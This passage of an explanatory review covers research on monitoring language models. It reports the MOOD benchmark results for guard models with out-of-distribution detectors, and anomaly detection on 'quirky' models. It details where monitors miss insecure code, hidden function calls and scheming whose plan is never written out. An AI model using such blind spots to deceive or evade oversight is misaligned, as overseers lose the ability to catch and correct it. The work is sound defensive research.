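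The test sets also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, which rules out the simplest shortcuts. They contain some labelling errors. For example, one "jailbreak" is a plain question about disputing a credit-card charge, and the assistant gives sensible advice.

The main measure is recall at a 1% false positive rate. Feng's team set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of new safe conversations from the familiar source, then measured the share of each unsafe set that it flagged.

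### Combining a guard model with OOD detectors

Feng's team compared the guard model, which gives each whole conversation a single score, with three additions:

- A guard ensemble trains five guard models and uses the highest of their scores, in the hope that the models will disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
- The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations, including the user's messages.
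- The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer hidden states on safe training conversations. It uses only the state at the last token.

A guard model's logits are much smaller than Mahalanobis distances, which typically ran from 50 to 100. The team therefore joined the scores with a weighted sum:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_OOD(x).

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 7. A conversation with a guard logit of −2 and a distance of 60 scores 4 and passes. Another with the same logit and a distance of 95 scores 7.5, so the monitor flags it even though the guard model rates both as equally safe. The team combined the two OOD detectors by normalising and averaging their scores.

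They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the guard model's recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. This required no examples of the new failures.

### Which failures the monitors caught

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
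|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
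| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report a rise in average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% as their main result, but that average includes kinds of failure the monitor was trained on. On the seven kinds it was not trained on, recall is lower and the gain is slightly larger, at about 8 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. The monitor misses almost all function-calling deception and insecure code, whichever detectors it uses.

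The ensemble averaged 37.1% over all eight sets, no better than a single guard model, because its five members gave highly correlated scores. Models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same examples can easily fail on the same inputs.

The team also asked instruction-tuned models to rate, from 0 to 100, how well a conversation followed a written set of principles. Average recall was 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and zero with the five other models. The models occasionally gave safe conversations very low ratings, so the threshold had to be set so low that few or no unsafe conversations were rated below it. Asking the model for its certainty worked better as an addition to the guard model, raising average recall to 41.2%.

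### Why the detectors helped with some failures and not others

Perplexity works best when a failure affects many tokens. Extreme flattery affects the whole reply, and the detector assigned low probability to much of its wording. In one function-calling example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Nearly every token in that conversation is normal for a function call, so averaging over all the tokens hides the few that are out of place.

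For Mahalanobis distance, Feng's team plotted the hidden states of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5-32B, in the directions where they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mainly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, and the detector added little to the guard model's recall on them. Function-calling deception and insecure code lay farther from it and had the largest relative gains in recall.

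Relative gains are misleading here because any increase from zero is infinite. For this model, adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall on insecure code from 0% to 3.2%, and on hidden calls from 0% to 0.4%. Jailbreak recall rose from 32.0% to 54.2%, a far more useful improvement. The low recall on insecure code and hidden calls is puzzling, since conversations that look so far from the familiar ones in the plot should be easy for a distance detector to catch. This may be because the plot shows the directions with the most variance, which Mahalanobis distance weights least.

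Recall depended heavily on the choice of hidden state. Feng's team tested hidden states from the pretrained model and the fine-tuned guard model, and reduced each conversation to one vector in three ways: the average over tokens, the maximum in each dimension and the last token. The guard model's last token gave an average recall of 44.8%. Mahalanobis distance hardly helped with the other five combinations, which gave between 39.3% and 40.6%, compared with 38.8% for the guard model alone. The team suggest that the last token is informative because the guard model classifies the conversation from that token's hidden state. But the comparison used the benchmark's own test sets, so the 44.8% is somewhat optimistic if the team chose the hidden state based on those results.

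The gain also depended on the false positive rate. At 0.5%, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, it rose from 44.1% to 50.2%, while Mahalanobis distance alone reached 56.3%. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would gain little from the OOD detectors.

### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng's team repeated the tests with three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Gemma 2. The table gives average recall over all eight sets.

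| Model | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 40.4% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen monitor with OOD detectors slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size. Feng and colleagues present this as a reason to add OOD detection before scaling up. The result depends heavily on the scheming set, where the small monitor already beat the large one without OOD detectors, 35.8% to 24.8%. On the six other new failures, the large monitor scored higher, 29.1% to 27.6%.

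With Gemma, the benefit almost vanished at the largest size. The team suspect that their training settings did not suit the 27-billion-parameter model. The rule for choosing λ may also have contributed, since the combined monitor's results are nearly identical to the guard model's on every test set, as they would be if λ were very small.

Training the guard model on more varied data is an alternative to OOD detection. To test it, Feng's team added some of the held-out failures to the training data and measured recall on the rest. In the "all-but-one" version, one guard model was trained on six of the seven held-out failures and tested on the seventh. In the "union" version, six guard models were each trained on a different one of those six failures, and a conversation counted as caught if any of them flagged it. The team reasoned that if variety itself helps, the single model should have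 higher recall than the six models combined.

| Failure left out of training | Original guard model | Original with both OOD detectors | Union of six | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
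| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The all-but-one model clearly beat the union on hidden calls and scheming but not on most other failures. Feng's team conclude that variety helps with some new failures but that developers should not rely on it alone.

The comparison may understate the value of variety. Each of the six specialists had a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the all-but-one model could flag only 1%.

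Varied training data also compares well with OOD detection. The all-but-one guard models averaged 51.8% over the seven failures, against 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Some of that lead comes from the two kinds of function-calling deception, which are similar enough that training on one helps with the other. Without those two sets, the averages are 58.3% and 54.3%. The OOD detectors did better on jailbreaks, so the two approaches seem to have different strengths, and a developer could use both. Neither approach made much progress on insecure code.

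### The cost in harmless conversations

Feng's team gave the safe Swahili conversations to their other monitors as well as the one that used Mahalanobis distance.

| Monitor | Average recall | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both perplexity and Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 97.8% |
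| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance had only 1.7 percentage points more recall than perplexity, but flagged nine times as many Swahili conversations. Suppose a service has a million conversations, all of them safe, and 2% are in Swahili. The Mahalanobis monitor would flag about 19,700 of the 20,000 Swahili conversations and about 9,800 of the other 980,000. About two-thirds of the false alarms would fall on the small group of users who write in Swahili, even though their language is the only unusual thing about their conversations.

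Feng and colleagues argue that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. Even 20 examples among tens of thousands can matter because of their effect on the covariance. Suppose the familiar conversations have a variance of only 0.0001 in a direction that reflects language, and Swahili conversations lie 1 unit from the mean in that direction. This adds 10,000 to their squared distance. If 20 of 40,000 reference conversations are in Swahili, they raise the variance in that direction to about 0.0006, and the amount added falls to about 1,700. The distances of familiar English conversations hardly change.

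The repair needs so few examples because all the Swahili conversations differ from the reference set in the same way. The same might be true of conversations involving a new product feature or a popular new file format. A thousand users who each paste in something different and strange would be harder to handle, because 20 examples of one oddity may not make another look familiar. Each kind of oddity also has to be common enough for someone to notice the false alarms. The result covers only one language, with conversations machine-translated from a familiar type, so it is weak evidence about harmless novelty in general.

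The Swahili test also included no unsafe conversations. The guard model flagged none of the safe ones, but that could mean either that it can tell safe Swahili text from unsafe or that it gives low scores to any text in the language. In the second case, adding Swahili to the reference set removes the only part of the monitor that would have reacted to harmful requests in Swahili.

### Does the benchmark favour OOD detectors?

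MOOD's main measure counts false alarms only on familiar conversations, while nearly all of the unsafe test sets are unfamiliar. A detector that perfectly separated new kinds of conversation from familiar ones, but did not assess safety, would flag every conversation in the seven new sets and only a random 1% of the familiar safe ones. It would score 100% recall on new failures, even though it would also flag every harmless conversation of a new kind.

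The measure therefore favours OOD detectors over guard models. If false alarms could make up at most 1% of traffic that was 2% Swahili, the threshold would have to rise until the Mahalanobis monitor flagged only about half of the Swahili conversations, and recall on the unsafe sets would probably fall too.

A fairer test would pair each failure with harmless conversations of the same form, such as riddles in cipher, secure completions of the same apps, and failed function calls that the assistant admits. Without such pairs, we cannot tell how much of the rise in jailbreak recall is due to the strange formats and how much to the harm.

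The measure is defensible, because Feng's team wanted to know whether monitors can catch failures that nobody foresaw, and a developer willing to review novel conversations may accept many false alarms to catch them. Even so, the detectors fell far short of the 100% that pure novelty detection would have achieved. Their low recall on function-calling deception and insecure code is especially striking because the measure did not penalise them for flagging unfamiliar but harmless function calls or code.

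### Looking for unusual processing instead of unusual text

Insecure code is hard to catch partly because both the request and most of the reply look normal. One possible solution is to look for changes in how the model produces its output. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this idea with a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In all the reference cases, the diamond stays on camera because it stays in the vault. In a new case, the model predicts the same picture, but because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag the new case because the usual reason for the picture no longer applies.

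This differs from ordinary OOD detection because, as ARC points out, a model can behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier. The same approach might catch a model that answered honestly in training because it needed to pass, then began to deceive once deployed. But the proposal requires a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, which ARC was still working on.

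A simpler approach is to apply outlier detectors to a model's hidden states, on the assumption that unusual processing makes those states unusual. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, building on earlier work by colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group.

### Models trained to err on cue

A *quirky* model is meant to answer as well as it can when the prompt contains a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a rule that is often wrong when the name is from another group, such as Bob. A typical question asks whether a character thinks that a certain city has more than a certain number of people. Such questions are harmless and ordinary, and the answer is just yes or no.

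The first version of the experiment used only two names. Detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but they could have done so by recognising the word "Alice". The later version has 16 names in each group. Researchers fit the detector to the easiest quarter of the questions, using four Alice-like names, and test it on the hardest quarter, using twelve names from each group that were not used in fitting. The detector can therefore succeed only if the model, which learned the two groups during fine-tuning, represents them differently.

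EleutherAI first ran this version on Mistral 7B, and Johnston and colleagues added Llama 3.1 8B. The main detector was Mahalanobis distance in the hidden states. The alternatives included:

- *Local outlier factor*, which checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do.
- Detectors based on *attribution*, an estimate of how much the answer would change if one part of the network gave its average output instead.
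- A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The score counts active features that were never active on the trusted questions.
- *Quantum entropy*, a variant of Mahalanobis distance that also uses the unlabelled test questions to find directions in which they vary more than the trusted ones.

Quantum entropy suits an operator who can collect a batch of conversations and look for anomalies afterwards. The other methods can score each input as it arrives. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all tasks.

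| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, hidden states | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, hidden states | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance, attribution | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Local outlier factor, attribution | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Sparse autoencoder, new features | – | 0.737 |
| Quantum entropy, hidden states | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Two other methods did worse on Mistral. A classifier trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements scored 0.642, and checking whether the answer changed when the prompt suggested a different one scored 0.506, no better than guessing.

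The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so researchers can test whether a detector responds to the rule or only to wrong answers. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.866 on questions where the two kinds of character would agree and 0.856 where they would disagree. The detector was therefore responding to how the model produced its answers rather than to the errors, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do.

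### Strong on arithmetic, unreliable elsewhere

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance with scores combined across layers. The Mistral results come from EleutherAI's tests and the Llama results from Johnston and colleagues. The last column shows whether Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama learned the quirk? |
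|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.964 | Yes |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.491 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 0.517 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.568 | 0.532 | No |

Llama's results on the last two tasks are expected, because detectors cannot find a quirk that a model has not learned. The city populations result is a real failure of detection, because Llama changed its answers in response to the names but Mahalanobis distance was no better than chance. The other detectors that worked on one input at a time also did poorly, with combined scores between 0.47 and 0.58, and quantum entropy reached only 0.54 even with access to the test questions.

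In the population task, the correct answer for Alice-like names was always yes in the easy questions and always no in the hard ones. This flaw probably doesn't explain the result, because it was also present for Mistral, where detection was perfect.

Llama also learned the quirk on a text sentiment task. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.541 on this task, compared with 0.741 for the best attribution-based detector and 0.789 for quantum entropy. EleutherAI describes Llama as less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection failed, but still "unambiguously quirky". The group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

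### Why clear changes in behaviour can stay hidden

EleutherAI found that detection depended on how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay in the hidden states. At each layer, the group measured

separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average hidden states for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test prompts. If the averages are 1 unit apart and the total variance is 100, the separation is 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found no strong detectors below roughly that level and few weak ones above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's.

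A large change in a model's behaviour may not produce a detectable change in its hidden states. A small signal can be enough to change the model's answer from yes to no, and that signal may be tiny compared with the variation due to the city, the number and the wording. In EleutherAI's data, the separation between the model's outputs explained only about 9% of the variation in the separation between its hidden states.

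An operator cannot use the separation to check a detector in advance, because calculating it takes labelled examples of the anomaly.

Adding more detectors of the same type is unlikely to help. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the sparse autoencoder. Attribution provided more independent information, with a correlation of 0.60. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, attribution raised the Mahalanobis AUROC for Mistral from 0.568 to 0.908. But the same detector scored only 0.404 on sentiment, and simply combining attribution with hidden states did not improve the average.

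Llama is the more capable of the two models, so detection might get harder as models improve. MOOD's results mostly suggest the opposite, since larger Qwen models made better monitors. Two quirky models from different developers are too few to establish a trend, and their quirks were simple habits taught by fine-tuning, with no intention to deceive.

### Ordinary prompts with unsafe replies

A detector that reads only the prompt has nothing to detect when the prompt is ordinary, which is partly why Tint also scores the reply. Controlling and sycophantic replies often follow everyday questions, and in MOOD the full monitor caught 89.7% of the controlling replies and 59.9% of the sycophantic ones. In both cases the harm affects the tone or advice of the whole reply, and the guard model made most of the detections. The same monitor caught 0.6% of insecure code, which may differ from secure code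 in one line.

The scheming results probably overstate how well these monitors would catch a model that concealed its aims. MOOD's definition of scheming requires the assistant to write out its hidden goal and its wish to avoid detection. The monitor reads that text, yet the monitor still missed almost half of the conversations. If the angry driver's assistant had not written out its plan, the monitor would have seen only friendly advice about taking a walk.

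If a plan never appears in the text, a monitor could detect it only from the model's internal activity. With the quirky models, this method worked on some tasks and failed completely on others. It also requires a reference set in which the model behaved well. ARC assumes a set of cases where the diamond appears safe only because it is safe. If a coding assistant was already inserting a subtle flaw before the operator collected the reference set, the detector would treat the hidden states that accompany that flaw as normal.
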